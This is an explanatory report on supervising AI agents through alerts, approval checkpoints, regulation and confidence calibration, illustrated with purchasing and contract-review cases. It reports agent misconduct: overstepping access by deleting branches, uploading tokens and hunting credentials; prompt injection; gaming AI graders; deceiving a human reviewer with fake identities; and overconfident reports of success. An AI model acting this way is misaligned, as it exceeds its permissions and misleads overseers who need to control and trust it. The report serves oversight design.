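# Live supervision of AI agents in professional work: alerts, confidence thresholds and alert fatigue

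## What an AI agent does and where a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software tools or sending messages, without a person telling it each step. The person or firm it acts for is the principal. Live supervision means checking the agent's work early enough to change what it does before it finishes. After-the-fact review means reading the logs, the results or a sample of them once the agent has taken its steps.

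The supervisor is the person who receives alerts and can approve, correct or stop the agent. An alert is a message that asks the supervisor to look at something the agent has done or is about to do. The owner of a small firm may be both principal and supervisor, while in a large firm the principal is the company and the supervisor is someone in purchasing or the legal department, who usually has other work to do. A busy agent takes far more steps than the supervisor can read, and too many alerts tire people, so someone has to choose which steps the supervisor will see.

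### The cycle

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build agents around large language models, describes the basic cycle as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe. The model receives a description of the task's current state. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, fetches any earlier notes or files relevant to the next step. The model picks an action, such as sending an email, running a command or opening a document, and the harness carries it out. The model receives the result as new input and revises its plan, and the cycle starts again.

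An agent stops when the model treats the task as complete or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. These limits prevent the agent from looping indefinitely and running up costs, but it can still take unwise steps while staying within them.

A simple chatbot stops after each answer, and the person who asked decides what to do with it. If the answer contains a wrong price, nothing happens until that person copies the price into a letter, and they may well notice the error first. An agent with the same wrong price in its plan sends the letter itself, reads the reply, and bases its next offer on that reply. The work continues without anyone having to check it, and an early error becomes an assumption behind the later steps.

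Supervision gets harder as the scale of the work grows. Some designs split the work between a planning agent and others that carry out the parts. On its product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, Anthropic reports that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, which is more than any supervisor can read as it happens.

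### Two examples

This report uses two invented cases throughout. In the first, a manufacturer needs 50,000 metal brackets and gives a purchasing agent a list of 20 suppliers and a price range of €4.00 to €4.60 per bracket. The agent writes to all 20 at once, compares the replies and makes counter-offers. It is allowed to agree to any price in that range. The upper limit protects the budget, and the lower one is there because a quote of €2.90, for example, probably means the supplier has a different bracket in mind.

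In the second, a company is about to take over another and wants to know what is in the target's 3,000 contracts. An agent reads them and lists the clauses that could cost the buyer money. The most important are change-of-control clauses, which let the other party end the contract or renegotiate its terms when the company changes owners. The agent sends nothing to outsiders. It writes a report that the buyer's lawyers rely on when they settle the price.

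A person can step into either job at several points:

| Point in the work | Purchasing agent | Contract-reading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | Approve the band, the supplier list and the opening message | Approve the list of clause types and try it on a few contracts |
| Before an action | Approve an unusual offer, or every acceptance | Rule on an ambiguous clause before the agent reads similar ones the same way |
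| When a result comes back | Read a supplier's odd reply before the agent answers it | Open a scan that the agent could not read |
| At any time during the run | Pause one negotiation or all 20 | Correct a category after the first hundred contracts |
| Before the result takes effect | Sign the purchase order | Read the listed clauses, and some contracts with none listed |

Zhou and colleagues find three common arrangements in working systems. In the first, the agent pauses before any consequential action and shows an approval prompt, an alert that holds it until a person says yes or no. In the second, the agent acts, but a person sees the result before the system commits it. In the third, the agent runs alone until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or a confidence score below some threshold, and then hands the decision to a person, which is called escalation.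 A firm can mix these by task and by tool. The manufacturer, for example, might let its agent request quotes freely but require a person's approval before it accepts one.

The purchasing job has an obvious place for such a gate, because most of the money depends on the moment of acceptance. The contract job has no comparable moment, because the agent makes a small, unseen decision each time it passes a contract as harmless, and a mistake on any of the 3,000 could be expensive.

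### Why an agent takes a harmful step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. They come from software work but also apply fairly well to bargaining and contracts.

The first problem is excess initiative, where the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the person would have approved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote code store. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to the structure of a live database. An agent that hit a login error searched configuration files for other credentials it might use. These steps are hard to catch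 because the reasoning behind them looks like competent problem-solving. The purchasing agent can overstep in the same way. Suppose a supplier will not go below €4.70, so the agent offers a two-year commitment and gets €4.55. A check on price alone would pass the deal because the price is inside the band, but the manufacturer now has a commitment that nobody authorised.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. It may take a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to a colleague. This case is close to excess initiative, as is the case of the deleted branches, which also began with a misreading. In the takeover, an agent would make a similar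 mistake if it read an old version of a contract and missed the later amendment that added a change-of-control clause.

Prompt injection can also divert an agent from its task. Someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them instead. Both running examples are exposed to this because the agents read documents from parties whose interests conflict with the principal's. A supplier could hide a line in a quotation that tells the buyer's agent to reveal the best rival offer. In the takeover, the contracts come from the side that wants a high price.

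The last reason is that the agent pursues aims of its own. Around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. Several stronger models have come out since, and opinions of them vary. In November 2026, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, saying that it often misjudges what the user wanted, drifts beyond the task and is good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. This is one writer's judgement, and most of the behaviour it describes is closer to excess initiative than to a hidden goal. The work aimed at the grader should worry a supervisor most, because supervision is also a kind of grading.

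Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. A supervisor can refuse to sign a bad purchase order without knowing what produced it, but the cause matters afterwards. If the agent misread a unit of measure, the same error may be in the other 19 negotiations. If it followed an instruction planted in something a supplier sent, the supervisor has reason to distrust everything else from that supplier.

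### How often agents still fall short

How much supervision is worth paying for depends on how often agents get the work right. The most direct public measure for paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, each with the written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators then compare the two versions and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no credit for work that is nearly right.

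In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best score by mid-2026 at 15.8%. Anthropic released its current model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives the model a score of 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best of these models still falls short on nearly six projects in ten.

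The index grades whole deliverables, so this does not mean that six steps in ten are harmful. Many failures are merely bad work. Among the 2025 agents, evaluators marked 45.6% of deliverables as poor in quality and 35.7% as incomplete. The projects lean towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling, and Mazeika and colleagues left out any that required dealing with the client, so the index provides little evidence about bargaining.

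*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a document-work benchmark that is closer to the takeover case. A model must find facts across several legal documents, and a submission with a material factual error scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. A high score on the Remote Labor Index is therefore a poor guide to which agent should read contracts.

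The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall for projects that took humans longer, so a supervisor can't use a job's length to predict where the agent will go wrong. It also found that good-looking output can hide a failure. One brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced it was malformed. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to catch this. An automated judge that the Center built passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

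The human evaluators in the original study needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, so checking may take far less time than doing the work. But the evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare with, which a supervisor does not have.

### Counting the errors of an alert system

An alert system can fail by staying silent about a bad step or by raising an alert about a good one. Suppose that the purchasing agent takes 1,000 steps in a week, that 20 of them are harmful or wrong, and that the system raises 65 alerts:

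| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step harmful or wrong | 16 | 4 (missed warnings) | 20 |
| Step fine | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

A missed warning is a harmful or wrong step for which the system raised no alert, and a false alarm is an alert about a step that was fine. The base rate is the share of all steps that are harmful or wrong (here 20 in 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of harmful or wrong steps that the system flagged (16 of 20, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged steps that were harmful or wrong (16 of 65, or about 25%). The threshold sets the balance between missed warnings and false alarms.

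Engineers often quote two other rates. Anthropic uses the false-negative rate, the fraction of dangerous actions that get through (4 of 20 here, or 20%), and the false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless actions that the system blocks. This example counts alerts instead of blocks, which gives a false-positive rate of 49 of 980, or 5%. Even at that rate, three in four alerts are false, because harmless steps far outnumber harmful ones. If only 2 steps in 1,000 were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 3%.

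Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Supervisors learn which alerts mattered by handling them, but the four missed warnings are among the 935 steps that nobody looked at. Checking a small sample of those steps can easily miss them, because a random 100 has about a 64% chance of containing none of the four.

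## Checking before, during or after the agent acts

A supervisor can check an agent's work before the agent starts, before a particular action, while the agent is working, or after it finishes. The timing determines which mistakes the supervisor can still prevent and how long the agent has to wait. Under plan approval, the agent describes what it intends to do and starts only after a person approves the whole plan. Under step approval, it shows an approval prompt before every action, or before every action of a certain kind. Under live monitoring, the agent acts without waiting while the supervisor watches and interrupts if something looks wrong. Under after-the-fact review, the supervisor checks the work only once the agent has taken its steps.

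| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What gets past it | Delay | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A misread goal or an unacceptable strategy | Trouble that arises once work has begun | One wait at the start | One careful reading |
| Step approval | Any single action that a person recognises as bad | Harm spread over many innocent-looking actions | A wait at every prompt | Grows with the number of prompts |
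| Watching with power to interrupt | The continuation of a bad course | The first bad action, unless the person sees it coming | None until someone interrupts | Constant, unless alerts call the person in |
| After-the-fact review | Repetition, and any damage that someone can still repair | Whatever became final before the review | None | As much as the reviewer chooses to give |

### What each arrangement costs

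Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* presents plan approval as a remedy for too many prompts. In the Plan Mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, the user reads the plan, edits it if necessary and approves it before the agent acts. Anthropic finds that users tend to care most about judging the overall strategy. The purchasing agent's plan might be to ask all 20 suppliers for quotes, drop the expensive ones and press the best three to undercut one another. A buyer who has relied on one of the suppliers for years can quickly delete the last step. But a plan can't cover replies that suppliers haven't written yet, and a hidden instruction in a quotation reaches the agent only after the supervisor has approved the plan.

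Step approval covers those later moments but takes much more time. If the supervisor must approve all 1,000 of the purchasing agent's weekly steps and spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take more than eight hours. If the supervisor has other work and answers after ten minutes on average, and the steps run one after another, the agent spends 167 hours of a 168-hour week waiting. Running the 20 negotiations side by side shortens the wait but doesn't reduce how much the supervisor has to read. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals.

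AWS recommends sorting actions by risk. The agent can read freely, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter checks. Fixed rules should do the sorting, because a language model that has read the same untrusted text as the agent could follow an instruction planted in it and rate a dangerous request as harmless. A reviewer may also permanently approve a routine operation if the approval names a specific command or resource, since approving a whole type of action would remove all human oversight of it.

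An approval also has to apply to exactly what the person saw. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that the agent cannot change the payment afterwards. Someone must also decide in advance what happens when nobody answers. AWS suggests a deadline, then a second reviewer, then a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action. In a negotiation, blocking isn't always safe, because the best quote may expire before anyone answers.

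Human oversight can make up most of the cost of running an agent. In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and the model's own processing made up 20 to 25%. The finding covers only one agent at one bank and is reported by a vendor, and other jobs will differ.

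Watching an agent as it works doesn't slow it down, but the supervisor has to step in before the harm happens. The purchasing agent can write to all 20 suppliers before a person has finished reading the first message. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. If the supervisor pauses a negotiation after the agent has sent a firm offer, the supplier can still accept it.

After-the-fact review is the easiest to fit into a working day, because the reviewer picks the hour and can read everything or only a sample, including some of the contracts that the agent passed as harmless. But a mistake can continue until the next review. If reviews take place every Friday, a wrong unit of measure can spoil a week's quotations.

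### The argument from irreversibility

Why pay for anything more than a good review at the end? The usual argument has three premises:

1. An agent can do some harm that nobody can undo, or that costs far more to undo than to prevent.
2. The harm happens sooner than a later review would find it.
3. A person who looked in time could recognise the harm and stop it.

When all three are true, a later review comes too late and a live check would help. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a small example. A man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system let it cancel other members' places, cancelled the place of the person just ahead of him, and could not restore it. The harm was immediate and final, and almost anyone asked to approve cancelling a stranger's booking would have refused. Bank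 transfers raise the same problem with more at stake. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies finance as the field where compensating for mistakes afterwards matters most, because nobody can reverse an executed payment.

The argument supports a timely check, but not necessarily one by a person. A booking system that blocked cancellations of other people's places would have protected the stranger better than any prompt, without taking up anyone's attention. The manufacturer can also have its software reject every price above €4.60. A supervisor's time is better spent on actions that no fixed rule can sort into good and bad.

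When an agent's actions can be reversed, the only case for live supervision is convenience. If someone can restore a deleted file or correct a record, reviewing the work afterwards and repairing it usually takes less effort than answering a stream of prompts. But a deleted file is recoverable only until the system overwrites the backup, and if an agent builds on its own early mistake, the repair grows with every step.

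Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the purchasing agent's 1,000 weekly steps would include eight irreversible ones, which a supervisor could easily approve one at a time. But Claude classified each call from that call alone, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most things. Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. By that standard, a purchasing agent that exchanges six messages with each of 20 suppliers acts irreversibly 120 times in one job. Most of those emails are harmless, though. A request for a quote can't be unsent, but it commits the manufacturer to nothing. A rule for when to prompt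 the supervisor should therefore depend on both what a message commits the principal to and whether it can be taken back.

Harm can also be irreversible but delayed. If the agent misses a change-of-control clause, the buyer loses nothing until it signs at the wrong price. A lawyer who checks the finished list a week before signing can prevent that loss as well as one who watches the agent read. Live checking still saves time, because a correction after the first hundred contracts spares the agent from rereading 3,000. The buyer can weigh that time against the attention live checking takes from the lawyer.

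The assumption people most often take for granted is that the supervisor can tell a good step from a bad one. A supervisor who can't adds delay without protection and takes the blame for approving bad steps. The supervisor may lack the expertise, the time or the relevant facts, and the agent may even fabricate those facts. SC Media reports on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The attempt was caught during the evaluation and nobody was harmed. AWS advises giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, which helps with honest mistakes. Against an agent like the one in that test, the reviewer needs evidence that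 doesn't come from the agent, and the firm does better to give the agent fewer permissions in the first place.

### Three hard examples

Suppose the purchasing agent emails a firm offer for 50,000 brackets at €4.40 each, open until Friday. If the supplier is in another country, the UN convention on international sales of goods may govern the deal. Under it, the offer takes effect when it reaches the supplier, and the buyer can withdraw it only if the withdrawal arrives no later than the offer. After that, a buyer can normally revoke an offer until the supplier sends an acceptance, but this offer can't be revoked because it sets a fixed period for acceptance. A person monitoring the outbox who sees the email a minute after it is sent is therefore too late to cancel the offer.

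Suppose the agent sends the same offer to a second supplier. Both prices are inside the band, both emails are polite and correct, and if both suppliers accept, the manufacturer has bought 100,000 brackets. The surplus costs €220,000. The harm happens quickly and can't be undone, so the argument for a check before sending is as strong as it can be. But a supervisor who sees only the second email in the approval prompt has no reason to refuse, so the prompt has to list the offers already open. Limiting the agent to one firm offer at a time in the approved plan would also work, particularly if software enforces the limit.

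A contract draft that nobody has seen yet is the opposite case. Suppose the agent writes a supply agreement with a disastrous liability clause and saves it in the manufacturer's own folder. The clause harms no one while it stays there, so the supervisor can let the agent finish and read the draft afterwards. The supervisor is then reviewing the drafting after the fact, but also approving the next step, sending the contract, and it is this approval that protects the manufacturer. If the agent can send email itself, or if the supplier has access to the folder, the manufacturer needs a check before the agent saves or sends anything. A quick look at the outline may be worthwhile in any case, because an agent that starts from the wrong template will produce 40 pages of wasted work.

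A run of small concessions is harder than either. The agent opens at €4.10 and raises its offer by three cents in each of twelve rounds, ending at €4.46. Each rise costs the manufacturer €1,500, which is small for an order of this size, but together they cost €18,000. Every price is inside the band. The manufacturer is not legally bound until someone accepts, but a supplier who has heard €4.46 will not go back to €4.10, so each step is hard to undo in practice.

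Step approval fails here even with an attentive supervisor, who would grant twelve reasonable requests and end up with a price that nobody chose. A supervisor who approves the final acceptance sees the total, but can then only pay it or walk away. A better check is a limit on the sum of the concessions, agreed in the plan, with an alert when the agent reaches it. Even then the supervisor needs to know the market, because €4.46 might be an excellent price for these brackets this month.

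### What experienced users do

Most of the evidence about which arrangement people choose comes from programmers. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but the user can switch on full auto-approval. Anthropic studied its use in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

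Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that people who approve fewer actions in advance aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

That may be right, but the two rates would look much the same even if users had become no more watchful. A user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it at the prompt. With prompts off, the user can refuse only by interrupting, so some of the new interruptions may be refusals that users would once have made at the prompt. Anthropic also plots the two rates separately against experience, so the extra interruptions might come largely from sessions in which prompts were still on.

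Other explanations fit too. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings lead beginners to approve each step. People who reach 750 sessions have presumably had good results with the agent, so they have more reason to trust it than people who gave up after ten.

Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude sorted by motive, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and in a further 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally.

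The figures show less checking before the agent acts and more intervention while it works. They don't show whether users ended up better protected, because neither rate measures how many of the harmful steps users stopped in time. A fall in intervention can also be harmless. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff probably had less to correct.

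In a newer study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, and few people could read approval prompts carefully for that long. Giving up these approvals is often sensible for programmers, because they can test code and compare versions before releasing anything. Lawyers can't test a contract this way. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower, or to take another form, wherever checking the work requires the same expertise as doing it.

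Among customers who build their own agents, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise less on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to foresee. The agent's own questions partly compensate for this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When the agent asks, the supervisor doesn't have to spot the right moment to step in, but the agent won't ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect.

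Anthropic argues from this that regulators should not require human approval of every action, since that would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and would benefit from lighter rules, but the arithmetic of 1,000 prompts a week supports its argument. The main rules so far don't require approval of every action.

### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The design must also help them remain aware of automation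 bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes with too little checking.

The article requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, which allows plan approval, watching the agent work, or a mixture of the two. It does not require a person to approve every step. Legislators required prior approval in one narrow field. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

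For an agent, halting in a "safe state" matters more than having a stop button. If a supervisor halts the purchasing agent while two firm offers are open, the manufacturer is still exposed, so the stop procedure would also have to list the open offers and revoke those it can. The power to stop an agent is only part of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents.

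The Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking as high-risk. Buying brackets and reading contracts for a takeover are not on the list, so Article 14 probably doesn't bind either firm in the running examples, though it would cover an agent that screened job applicants. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the binding dates.

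In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) opened a consultation on proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, which explicitly cover AI agents. Under the proposal, institutions should apply human oversight and other controls in proportion to the risk of each use. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, oversight should allow for automation bias and decision fatigue, and institutions should document interventions.

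The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that an institution must consider how much autonomy it has given a system and what would happen if the system performed badly. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for much stricter control. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for controls over a system's life, including human oversight, apply from 7 October 2028. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* says that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need.

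A more concrete design came in July 2026, when the authority and a group of banks and technology firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR. It places a software checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the checkpoint first confirms which registered agent made the request. It then compares the proposed action with the institution's rules and the customer's mandate, and returns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. A tamper-evident log records each decision.

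If the manufacturer borrowed this design, the checkpoint could deny an offer of €4.70, escalate a two-year commitment to the supervisor and allow a request for a quote. It would stop a second firm offer only if someone had written a rule about offers already open. SAFR is also voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what financial supervisors expect.

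Other bodies also prefer selected checkpoints. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, published its final recommendations on AI in October 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the board wants institutions to define the specific conditions under which an agent must ask for human approval. The board also dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, says that high-stakes and irreversible actions need approval. It also tells organisations to audit their human oversight regularly, because a checkpoint may stop working once the supervisor has learned to trust the agent.

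## What sets off an alert, and whether confidence scores can be trusted

Software can raise an alert because an action breaks a fixed rule, because a separate model rates the step as risky, or because the agent itself reports uncertainty.

A fixed rule checks details of an action that ordinary software can read, such as the amount, the recipient and whether anyone can undo it. The manufacturer might want an alert on every acceptance and on every email to an address outside the supplier list. The rule gives the same result every time, whatever text a supplier has hidden in a quotation. But it covers only what its author thought of, and it treats everything in a category alike. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, point out that a check by category can treat writing to a scratch file the same as deleting a user's home directory.

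A separate model reads the agent's step in context. It can flag an email that promises two years of orders when the instructions never mentioned a commitment, even if nobody wrote a rule about commitments. But it can be wrong, it works only from the information it receives, and a planted instruction can mislead both it and the agent.

The agent's own doubt is useful when the problem lies in the task itself, such as when two versions of a contract conflict or the brief doesn't say whether the price includes delivery. It doesn't help when the agent is wrong but confident, because the agent won't ask. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's coding agent, the model can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, but it waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

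| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on price and recipient | An offer of €4.70, or an email to an unknown address | A two-year commitment at an allowed price |
| Separate model | The two-year commitment | A second firm offer, if nobody has given the model the list of open offers |
| Agent's own doubt | A quote that may or may not include delivery | A unit of measure that the agent misread without noticing |

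A firm can use all three together, and the rules are the cheapest to run. A rule either fires or doesn't, but the other two triggers usually depend on a confidence score, a number meant to estimate how likely a step or answer is to be right. Someone has to decide how low that score can fall before the system alerts the supervisor.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to have the software ask the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to each answer. This takes one extra line of text and works with any model.

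Another method takes the confidence score from the model's calculations. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the contract-reading agent must answer yes or no to whether a clause is a change-of-control clause, software can use the probability of "yes" as the score. However, many companies that sell models don't reveal these probabilities. *DualStake* (2026) also notes that the probabilities can reflect the true uncertainty poorly after a developer trains the model to follow instructions. Longer answers are harder to score because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, even when the text is right.

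The software can also put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight readings out of ten find a change-of-control clause, the score is 80%. The software has to compare answers by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, observe that this comparison is much harder for actions, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. Two draft emails to a supplier may differ only in the words "subject to contract", but only the draft without them is a binding offer.

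Agreement measures consistency, but one model or several can be consistently wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to forecast whether coding tasks would succeed. All three made the same forecast on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

Researchers have also tried less direct signals. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted whether agents would succeed from the model's internal values as it chose its actions. On command-line, database and Python tasks, this worked better than using signals from the model's output. They used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and a firm that rents a closed model can't use this method because it can't see those values. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence from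 the whole run, for example from how sharply the scores change between steps.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between confidence scores and results. Of the items scored 80%, about 80% should be right. Suppose the contract-reading agent classifies 1,000 clauses and gives each one of three scores, and lawyers then check them all:

| Confidence score | Clauses | Right | Share right | Gap |
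|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | none |

The agent is overconfident in the top two rows. The average gap, weighted by the number of clauses in each row, is 6 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error and would write it as 0.06.

An alert system also needs scores that rank wrong answers below right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The agent in the table reaches about 0.69.

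Scores can have either quality without the other. The agent was right on 810 of the 1,000 clauses, so if it scored every clause 81%, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which clauses a lawyer should read. If it instead scored every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98%, it would be badly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two scores would flag every mistake.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If past answers with a confidence score of 95% were right 90% of the time, the firm can read 95% as 90%. This correction requires checked answers, and it can't improve the ranking because it leaves the answers in the same order.

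### How well agents predict their own success

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changes across several files. After an agent wrote a solution, another agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a second version, the researchers instructed the inspecting agent to look for bugs first.

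| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast | Forecast after bug hunt | AUROC | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were heavily overconfident, and their ranking was close to chance. Across all the methods in the study, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher. A supervisor who set alerts for confidence below 70% would have received none for most of the failures. Kaddour and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Barkan, Black and Sourbut that found the same systematic overconfidence when models predicted their success on coding tasks.

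The bug hunt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by about the same amount on good and bad solutions. Correcting its ordinary scores against known results worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The other two models' forecasts fell more on failed tasks, which suggests that the search found real faults, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

Falling confidence during the run was no more useful as a warning. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell in 97% of runs, including those that went on to succeed. An alert set off by such a fall would have interrupted almost every task.

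In all three models, forecasts made before any work began ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary forecasts made afterwards, but the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the inspecting agent, and one case fits this well. Before the work, an agent gave a change to a web browser a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the inspecting agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

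*ResearchGym* (2026) reports similar optimism from agents doing machine-learning research. One agent described its work as being in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method scored 3,395. The agent had just changed the code or launched a job and had not yet tested the result.

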